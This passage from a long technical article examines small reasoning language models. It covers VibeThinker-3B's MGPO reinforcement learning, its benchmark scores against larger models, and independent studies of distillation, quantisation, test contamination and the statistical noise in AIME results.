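Xu and colleagues call their approach the Spectrum-to-Signal Principle. Fine-tuning provides a spectrum of plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning amplifies the correct ones. They write that the merged model did best on both pass@K and pass@1. However, they give no scores for a merge of checkpoints chosen by pass@1, so the benefit of choosing checkpoints for variety remains unmeasured.

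### MGPO: more weight on half-solved problems

The reinforcement learning method is MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization, or MGPO. It modifies a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and the training program compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise), its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

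where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the group teaches nothing.

MGPO multiplies every advantage by a weight that depends on $p$, the share of the group's attempts that were correct:

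$$w(p) = e^{-\lambda D(p)}, \qquad D(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

$D$ measures how far the success rate is from 50%, where the outcome of an attempt is most uncertain. $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight falls as $p$ moves away from 50%, and with $\lambda = 0$ the method is plain GRPO. The table shows the calculation for two problems, with $\lambda = 1$ chosen only for illustration.

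| | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $D(p)$ | 0 | 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 |
| Weight $w(p)$ | 1 | 0.69 |
| Advantage of a correct attempt, before and after weighting | 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.23 |
| Advantage of a wrong attempt, before and after weighting | −1, −1 | −3, −2.08 |

Plain GRPO already emphasizes problems the model solves half the time. The average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is 1 for such a problem and 0.6 for one solved 90% of the time. MGPO widens this gap by lowering the 0.6 to 0.42. A problem solved 10% of the time gets the same weight, 0.69, as one solved 90% of the time, which reduces the credit for a rare success on a hard problem. Neither VibeThinker paper reports an experiment comparing MGPO with plain GRPO on the same model, which would be needed to judge whether that trade is worthwhile.

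VibeThinker-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics first, then programming, then science. Before each stage, the team removed problems that the current model always solved or never solved. Programs checked the mathematical answers, ran the code against tests and compared the science answers with the correct ones.

Xu and colleagues also changed the limit on how much the model could write. VibeThinker-1.5B had started with a limit of 16,000 tokens, later raised to 32,000, which saved computing time and gave better results. With the 3-billion model, a tight early limit cut off many solutions and damaged its ability to reason at length. Raising the limit later didn't fully repair this, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start. They suspect that early limits had mostly removed rambling from the smaller model, and that the larger one, which had learned from cleaner solutions,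 had less rambling to remove.

Solutions that long take a lot of memory for a phone. The model has 36 attention layers with two sets of keys and values per layer, so the cache for 64,000 tokens takes about 2.4 GB at 16-bit precision, on top of 6.2 GB for the parameters. The total exceeds the 8 GB of memory in an iPhone 17, though compressing the parameters would make it fit.

### Shorter solutions and self-distillation

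A further round of mathematics training rewarded shorter correct solutions with up to 0.2 more than the usual 1, and longer correct ones with up to 0.2 less. If a group had two correct solutions, of 10,000 and 40,000 tokens, they would receive 1.2 and 0.8. The average reward for correct answers stays at 1 and wrong answers still get nothing, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer.

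Training a model on one subject after another can make it lose earlier skills. To counter this, Xu and colleagues collected correct solutions from the checkpoints saved after the mathematics, programming and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on all of them. They call this self-distillation because the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. They preferred solutions that the model being trained found fairly improbable, since it had more to learn from them, but excluded the least probable ones, which were often badly formatted. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

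Raschka, a researcher outside the company, points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that nobody can tell how much each of these stages contributed to the gain, because the team didn't test the effect of removing each one. The team also didn't publish the total computing time, so the first model's $7,800 cost is little help in estimating the cost of the second.

### Scores beside larger models

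VibeThinker-3B's mathematics scores are averages over 64 runs, except for IMO-AnswerBench, which uses 16. Its programming scores are averages over 8 runs. OJBench is a harder set of programming contest problems than LiveCodeBench.

| Model (billions of parameters) | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B (3) | 94.3% | 80.2% | 38.6% | 70.2% |
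| SmolLM3 (3) | 41.0% | 29.1% | 5.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 84.0% | 62.0% | 23.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 93.2% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (671) | 94.2% | 80.8% | 48.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 (744) | 95.8% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000) | 93.3% | 85.0% | 54.7% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (undisclosed) | 91.7% | 87.4% | 58.8% | 91.9% |

The rivals' scores come from their developers' reports, public leaderboards and official records, so prompts, length limits and grading may differ. The problems may differ too, even when the test has the same name. In the earlier paper, Xu and colleagues explain that "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean either 131 problems or 454, and that the larger set usually gives higher scores. Stronger frontier models have also appeared since June 2026, so the table no longer compares VibeThinker-3B with the best models.

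AIME is no longer hard enough to separate these models. The five largest-scoring systems outside the small-model range differ by 4.1 percentage points, or little more than one of the 30 problems. VibeThinker-3B clearly belongs in that group on this exam, but its place within the group means almost nothing. IMO-AnswerBench, with 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, is more informative. There VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4%, against 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 82.5% for GLM-5. (It scores higher when it also checks claims from its own solutions, including 97.1% on AIME 2026.)

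VibeThinker-3B also outperforms other small models. It beats Qwen3.5-4B by 10 points on AIME 2026 and 18 on LiveCodeBench, and it more than doubles SmolLM3's scores on both. Differences in prompts or grading are unlikely to explain margins this large.

VibeThinker's benchmark scores could still reflect contamination. Xu and colleagues argued in 2025 that their first model's pretraining data couldn't have included AIME 2025, because Alibaba released the base model in September 2024. That argument doesn't cover the training data they added afterwards, and their filter, which looks for shared ten-word sequences, can miss paraphrases. Outside researchers also dispute whether Qwen2.5 models were trained on older tests.

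### Thirty-two LeetCode problems

Newer problems are the better defence, so the Weibo team also tested VibeThinker-3B on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model tried each of 32 problems, from eight contests of four, four times. Of its 128 submissions, 123 (96.1%) passed all the hidden tests. *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, in The Decoder, mistakenly reports this as 123 of 128 problems.

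Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failed submissions came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. VibeThinker-3B probably failed the same hard problem on all four tries. Four tries at one problem aren't independent, so its lead over GPT-5.2, which passed 122 submissions, doesn't show that it is the better model.

Some of the other rankings look odd. GLM-5 is 5 points ahead of VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench but almost 20 behind on the LeetCode contests, where 98 of its submissions passed. The other models' results apparently come from a public LeetCode ranking, whose settings may have put some models at a disadvantage. The test is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new contest problems, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the large models ranked below it.

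### Does reasoning compress while knowledge doesn't?

Xu and colleagues call their general conclusion the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They suggest that reasoning about checkable problems relies on a few reusable operations that a small model can hold, such as searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. Broad knowledge needs many parameters because facts are numerous and mostly unrelated, so each one takes up room.

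The GPQA-Diamond results fit this if VibeThinker-3B is compared only with the largest models. It matches DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026, but on GPQA-Diamond it trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points and Gemini 3 Pro by almost 22.

Size alone can't explain VibeThinker-3B's gap on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B scores 6 points higher there with only about a third more parameters, though it is far behind VibeThinker-3B in mathematics and programming. It also beats the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which scores 75.0%. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in 2026, while VibeThinker-3B is built on an older model specialised in code, and its later training concentrated on contest problems. Both choices could have left it with less scientific knowledge.

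The gains from the 1.5-billion to the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker also fit the hypothesis poorly. The GPQA-Diamond score rose by 23.5 points, more than the 17 points gained on AIME 2025. The newer model had a different base and additional science training, so the extra parameters may account for little of the gain. If so, the GPQA-Diamond score depends heavily on training, as reasoning does under the hypothesis.

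The other half of the hypothesis, that difficult reasoning needs few parameters, looks weaker on OJBench. Every answer there can be checked, so the hypothesis predicts that VibeThinker-3B should keep up with larger models.

| Larger model | Its lead on OJBench | Its lead on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 2.9 points | 9.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.8 points | 12.2 points |
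| GLM-5 | 16.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 points | 21.7 points |

VibeThinker trails the strongest models by about as much in hard programming as in science. AIME probably makes reasoning look more compressible than it is, because the large models already score close to the maximum. The OJBench results don't refute the hypothesis, since percentage points on different tests aren't directly comparable and contest programming also requires knowing algorithms. But they show that small models match large ones only on some checkable tasks.

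GPQA-Diamond is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since its questions require reasoning as well as facts. A test of plain recall, such as AA-Omniscience, would measure knowledge more directly. Facts plausibly take more parameters to store than methods do, but showing this would require comparing models of several sizes with the same pretraining and later training.

### When long solutions hurt

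VibeThinker's success is surprising given earlier work on distillation. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One experiment compared training on long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which included reconsideration and backtracking, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another compared Qwen teachers of 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

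| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

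Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and the larger students did better with long ones. The pattern for teachers is less consistent, because both students with 3 billion parameters did slightly better with the larger teacher.

The differences at 3 billion parameters are not very reliable. Each model was tested only once, and a single AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap between long and short solutions for Llama-3.2-3B. The gaps of 4 to 7 points for the smallest students are more convincing. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) also cites later work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long-solution data.

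One reason seems to be that the students copy the style of long reasoning without controlling it. Training most changed the probability of words like "wait" and "but". In one example from Li and colleagues, the student trained on long solutions repeated itself without stopping. Training Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9, better than either kind alone, with answers of about 1,250 tokens instead of 3,400.

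### Training below one billion parameters

Imitation did even worse at half a billion parameters. *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a 2026 conference as *Effective Learning for Small Reasoning Models*, compared training methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using about 7,000 problems from GSM8K's training set.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
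|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Distillation from a larger model's solutions | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 13.8% |

Both kinds of imitation more than halved the MATH-500 score, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. Used alone, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score by 8.5 points and the MATH-500 score by one point, though the MATH-500 gain is only five problems and could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning alone beat every combination of methods on four of five tests, although Zhuang and colleagues conclude that combinations often do better than single methods.

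Reinforcement learning also worked for a slightly larger model on a different task. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, without a teacher model. In the best run, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven tests, rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. Six of the tests used no questions from the training dataset. Alibaba had already given the model some training after pretraining, using undocumented methods that may have included a teacher.

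Jayadas and colleagues compared rewarding only exact matches, as is usual in mathematics, with giving partial credit for overlapping words. At the longest training length that all the runs reached, training with exact-match rewards gave an average score of 27.1%, and the two partial-credit versions gave 30.5% and 30.7%. The exact-match version came last in all three repetitions, even though the test also counted exact matches. This ranking is suggestive rather than firm, because there were only three repetitions and checkpoints were chosen by their scores on the reported tests.

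They propose an explanation that follows from the GRPO formula. Each group had five attempts, and early in training fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. If every question had a 4.6% chance of success, all five attempts would fail in about 79% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Partial credit lets the method distinguish a near miss from an answer that is far off. Larger groups might have the same effect, but they didn't test this.

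The search experiment is also relevant to the compression hypothesis, because a model that can look facts up doesn't have to store them. VibeThinker-3B can't easily look facts up, since its developers didn't train it to use tools.

### What reconciles the results

The learnability gap comes from comparing two kinds of imitation on a small dataset, so it doesn't show that small models can't learn from long solutions. The main difference from VibeThinker is probably the amount of data. MobileLLM-R1, with under a billion parameters, learned well from 6.2 million long solutions, more than 800 times as many as Li and colleagues used. A small model may learn only to ramble from a few thousand long solutions but learn to reason from millions. There does seem to be a lower limit on model size, since MobileLLM-R1's two smaller versions got worse at GSM8K.

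The starting model may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found a smaller gap for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which resembles the base of VibeThinker-1.5B. But they also found a larger gap for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and both VibeThinker models started from base models.

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. The base model of VibeThinker-1.5B produced few, solving 4.3% of AIME 2025 and none of LiveCodeBench, so distillation came first to make correct solutions more common. Distillation can go fairly far by itself, and it took NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter OpenReasoning-Nemotron to about 40% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning can then improve a distilled model further. In DeepScaleR, it raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 43.1%. VibeThinker used both methods, with more varied solutions and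 room for long outputs.

The 0.5-billion experiments lacked most of these conditions. Zhuang and colleagues had few examples, mostly easy arithmetic, and limited answers during reinforcement learning to 2,048 tokens, less than half the length of the shortest solutions in VibeThinker-3B's second fine-tuning stage. Their starting model could already solve nearly half of GSM8K, so it could learn from its many successful attempts without a teacher, and imitation mainly disrupted its existing abilities.

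## Independent tests of small solvers

Most of the scores so far, including VibeThinker's, come from the organisations that built the models. Raschka points this out for VibeThinker's 3-billion-parameter version. Developers choose the prompts, the settings and which test results to publish. Outside researchers have mostly confirmed that small models can solve multi-step problems, but they have also cast doubt on many specific claims.

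### ThinkSLM: one protocol for 72 models

Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) made the broadest independent comparison in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, presented at the EMNLP 2025 conference as ThinkSLM. They tested 72 models from six families on eight public benchmarks and six sorting tasks, repeating most experiments three times. The 72 include compressed versions of the same models, and "small" in their study means up to about 30 billion parameters.

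Small models often give a correct answer in an unexpected format, so their scores depended heavily on how they were graded. Human graders accepted 43 of SmolLM2's answers to 100 GSM8K problems, while a widely used automatic testing program gave the model a score of 18. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, human graders accepted 81 and the program gave a score of 22. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the human graders on at least 99% of these answers, so Srivastava and colleagues used it to grade GSM8K and used the cheaper GPT-4o for multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that GPT-4 sometimes marked nonsense as correct.

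The table gives their results for the main models with three billion parameters or fewer, and for two larger ones.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.8% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 47.5% | 48.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 29.1% |
| Hymba-1.5B | 53.8% | 66.8% | 64.7% | 7.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 46.2% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 16.8% |
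| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 83.7% | 76.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.1% | 94.4% | 83.7% | 97.3% |

The model family matters about as much as size. Qwen2.5-0.5B matches SmolLM2 on GSM8K with less than a third of the parameters, and Qwen2.5-3B matches an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Srivastava and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data and its later training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples to the prompt barely changed the stronger small models' GSM8K scores.

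The small models look weaker on the sorting tasks, which asked them to put 8, 16 or 32 numbers in order and gave no credit for a partly correct list. The numbers were randomly generated, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Qwen2.5-3B trailed the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 20 points. With 32 numbers, some of them negative, no model of three billion parameters or fewer got more than 1% of the lists right, while Llama-3.1-70B got 88%. Sorting also requires copying a long list without slips, so it isn't a pure test of reasoning. Still, Qwen2.5-3B's 11-point lead over Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K disappears on the sorting tasks. Qwen may have had more training in mathematics, or it may have seen some of the GSM8K questions during training.

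These models all date from 2024 or earlier, before small models trained on long solutions became common, so the study can't confirm or refute VibeThinker's results.

### What compression costs

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. The website for *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* says it preserves at least 99% of a model's accuracy at 4 to 8 bits. That holds for the large Qwen2.5 models but not for the small ones.

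| Qwen2.5 version | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, 8-bit | GSM8K, 4-bit | Sorting, 16-bit | Sorting, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 46.8% | 46.9% | 34.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 29.1% | 21.1% |
| 3 billion | 84.7% | 85.2% | 81.8% | 39.9% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.6% | 57.7% | 33.7% |
| 32 billion | 95.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 87.3% |

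Quantising to eight bits causes no measurable loss on GSM8K. At four bits, the half-billion-parameter model loses a quarter of its score, and the 3-billion model loses three points on GSM8K and ten on sorting. The paper acknowledges that compression harms small models more, but adds that they rarely need it. They often do on phones, and Liquid AI's phone measurements for LFM2.5, for example, used about four bits per parameter. A small model run this way may perform noticeably worse than its published 16-bit scores suggest, although newer quantisation methods may lose less.

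Running a compressed larger model is better than running a smaller one uncompressed. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B takes up 2.0 GB on disk and scores 81.8% on GSM8K, while the 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up 2.9 GB and scores 70.0%. The two models are level on sorting.

Pruning, which removes parameters altogether, did far more damage. Llama-3.1-8B with two of every four weights removed fell from 83.5% to 51.9% on GSM8K and from 60.1% to 15.9% on sorting, even after distillation on 13 billion tokens meant to repair the damage. Pruned models often answered science and common-sense questions with nonsense, perhaps because the repair data was mostly GSM8K. The study's negative finding on distillation applies only to this kind of repair, not to the distillation that taught VibeThinker and MobileLLM-R1 to reason. There is also little evidence here on pruning models that were already small.

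### Altered problems and faulty solutions

A model that has only memorized GSM8K's problems should do worse on altered versions of them. GSM-Plus alters the problems in eight ways, such as replacing the numbers, rewording the text or inserting an irrelevant fact. Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.7% on the original problems and 68.3% on the altered ones, a drop of 16.4 points. Qwen2.5-32B dropped 12.7 points and Llama-3.1-70B dropped 11.5. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust.

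Slightly more than half of the small model's loss comes from one of the eight changes, called critical thinking. These problems leave out a fact that the solver needs, and the right response is to notice the gap. Qwen2.5-3B did so 16% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 55%. Over the other seven changes, Qwen2.5-3B averages 75.8%, which is 9 points below its original score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen loses 6 points on those seven and the 70-billion-parameter Llama loses 7, so the small model is only slightly more fragile on problems that have an answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.1% on reworded problems, so it evidently doesn't depend on the exact wording. It lost almost 7 points when the numbers were changed.

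Srivastava and colleagues chose benchmarks published after June 2024 so that the problems couldn't be in the training data of models trained before then. This doesn't rule out exposure for Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024. Every altered problem also closely resembles a GSM8K problem that has been online since 2021.

The study also gives early evidence that a small model can solve problems well but judge solutions poorly. In MR-GSM8K, a model must decide whether a solution to a GSM8K-type problem is correct, locate the first error and explain what went wrong. Qwen2.5-3B solves about 85% of GSM8K, but it rejected only 40% of the wrong solutions, while accepting 87% of the correct ones. It located the first error in 10% of the wrong solutions and explained it properly in 4%. (The paper's description swaps the acceptance and rejection rates, but that would mean Llama-3.1-8B located the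 error in 35% of wrong solutions while recognising only 17% of them as wrong.)

### GSM1k: fresh problems in the style of GSM8K

A more direct test for contamination is to write new problems that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K at the data company Scale AI. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones with the same number of steps. The writers used no language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed both a quality audit and a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer. The team then discarded more problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, leaving the 1,205 that make up GSM1k.

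The comparison depends on GSM1k being about as difficult as GSM8K, which Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is if anything slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K each did about equally well on both sets.

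The largest drop among the models tested was 8 points on the new problems. Almost every version and size of the phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading proprietary models showed little or no drop. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, lost about 6 points. With more than a thousand problems in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

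Leaked test problems are one possible cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, though the relationship is loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). For phi, another possible cause is training on synthetic exercises that resemble GSM8K, which would also help more with GSM8K than with anything else. Phi-1's overlap check covered only HumanEval, so it doesn't settle this.

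Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but most of it reflected real ability. The model solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

### What Qwen2.5 remembers

Contamination matters more for the Qwen2.5 family because so many small reasoning models start from it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a test problem and let them continue. The next table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word. The LiveMathBench problems date from May 2025, after all of these models came out.

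| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The MATH-500 column is hard to explain unless the Qwen models had already seen the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% when it saw the full text. Some of those answers may be guesses, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 15% right from the same fragments, but guessing does not explain how a model could reproduce a missing sentence exactly.

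Memorization of this kind can also make a training method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized. Part of the rise also came from formatting. The untrained model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 given the bare problem but only 50.6% with Alibaba's chat formatting, so a score measured before training can be much too low.

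The smallest model in these tests has 4 billion parameters. Among the Qwen3 base models, the share of MATH-500 problems completed exactly rises with size, from 22% at 4 billion parameters to 32% at 8 billion and 44% at 14 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from which Weibo built VibeThinker-1.5B has therefore probably memorized less than the 7-billion version, though it may well have been trained on the same text.

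### Which VibeThinker scores this could affect

Both VibeThinker models start from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba released in 2024, so the table treats the base model and Weibo's added training data separately.

| Result | When the problems appeared | Could the base model have seen them? | Could Weibo's added data include them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: MATH-500, 95.0% | 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5B: AIME 2024, 80.3% | February 2024 | Yes | Yes |
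| 1.5B: AIME 2025, 74.4% | February 2025 | No | Possibly |
| 3B: AIME 2026, 94.3% | February 2026 | No | Possibly |
| 3B: LeetCode contests, 96.1% | 25 April to 31 May 2026 | No | Very unlikely |

The findings of Wu and colleagues apply directly to only the first two rows. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points lower, so the gap doesn't suggest unusual memorisation. VibeThinker also solved about three quarters of AIME 2025, which was held after its base model was released, so anything the base model remembered from AIME 2024 can't have helped much.

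For AIME 2025 and 2026, the remaining risk is in the later training. Old exam problems do end up in training data. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on its low-effort setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any working. The problems in the same positions on the 2026 exam took it 755 and 1,627 tokens. Weibo published VibeThinker-3B on 15 June 2026, four months after AIME 2026, which is long enough for problems and solutions to spread online. Paraphrased versions could have got past the filter that Xu and colleagues used.

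The LeetCode contests are the best evidence that VibeThinker-3B solves problems it has never seen, although Weibo ran this test too. The last contest ended two weeks before publication, so leaked solutions to it could have helped the model only if they were added at the very end of its many training stages.

Outside researchers have tested other small models on the 2026 exam. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.7% on AIME 2026 over 24 answers per problem. It averaged 36.7% on AIME 2025, close to what both Meta and Liquid AI had measured. *LOCKS* (2026) reports 59.2% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026. Both models are unmodified Alibaba releases that predate the exam, so leaked 2026 problems can't have raised either score.

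Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.7% on AIME 2024, 10 points higher than on AIME 2026. OLMo-3-7B, tested in the same way, scored about the same on both exams (70.1% on AIME 2024 and 71.1% on AIME 2026). Memorization of the older exam might explain Qwen3-1.7B's gap, but so might chance, because each exam has only 30 problems.

### How far an AIME score moves

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem drawn at random from all problems of AIME difficulty. The standard error of its score on one run through $n$ problems is

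$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that solves 30% of such problems, the score on a 30-problem test has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 30} = 0.084$, or 8.4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall between 14% and 46%. On a 500-problem test, the standard error would be 2 points.

This error comes partly from the randomness of each run and partly from the choice of problems, and the results for Qwen3-1.7B allow a rough estimate of each. On AIME 2026 it scored 35.0%, 35.8% and 33.3% with three random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), averaged over eight answers per problem. Across the three years' exams, the spread between seeds implies that a single run varies by about 5 points. The formula gives a total error of about 9 points at this score. Since variances add, the choice of problems contributes $\sqrt{9^2 - 5^2}$, or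 about 7 points. Averaging 64 runs, as Weibo did, reduces the error from randomness to 0.6 points but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4% on AIME 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0%, a difference of little more than one problem. Both models took the same exam, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than the formula suggests, but it is still weak evidence that the small model is better. VibeThinker's gain over its own base model, which scored 4.3%, is 21 problems, too many to plausibly attribute to luck.

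Scores also vary with the random seed, sampling settings and hardware. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, six of them with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran each with 20 seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the binomial formula can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points for 30 problems. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

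Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. At the time, published results were based on anywhere from one run to 64. Larger models' results vary too, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can look quite different.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models under one set of conditions, many scored well below their published AIME 2024 results. Most of these models were built by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and their gains were no larger than the variation between runs of that starting model. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning gave distilled models little or no statistically significant improvement, while supervised fine-tuning gave steadier gains. Reinforcement-trained models also did markedly worse on the newer AIME 2025.

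That conclusion weakens the case for DeepScaleR, whose published AIME 2024 score was 43.1%, against 28.5% for its starting model. But DeepScaleR's developers averaged 16 runs, and averages vary less than single runs. The remaining noise is only a point or two, so seeds alone can't explain a gain of almost 15 points. Different settings might explain much of it. The retest dates from April 2025 and covers fairly light reinforcement learning. VibeThinker-1.5B came seven months later and scored 52 points higher than the same distilled model on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

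### Breadth

Contest mathematics is a narrow basis for comparing a small model with a large one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines a range of evaluations into its Intelligence Index. On 2 December 2026, it gave OpenBMB's new model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a score of 11. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.77 billion are active, meaning they are used for any one token.

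The model's total size is five times the limit for a small model. It needs about 7.5 GB at four bits per parameter, nearly all the memory of an 8 GB phone, although it uses about as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model. Its score of 11 is the highest on the index for any open model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters, so every open model there with three billion parameters or fewer must rank below it.

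Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion active parameters but scores only 6, so active parameters alone don't determine the score. Slightly larger open models do better. K2 Horizon MoVA, with 36 billion total parameters and about 4 billion active, scores 14, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scores 20. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank higher still. In Weibo's comparison on AIME 2026, by contrast, every large model that beat VibeThinker-3B was within two points of it.

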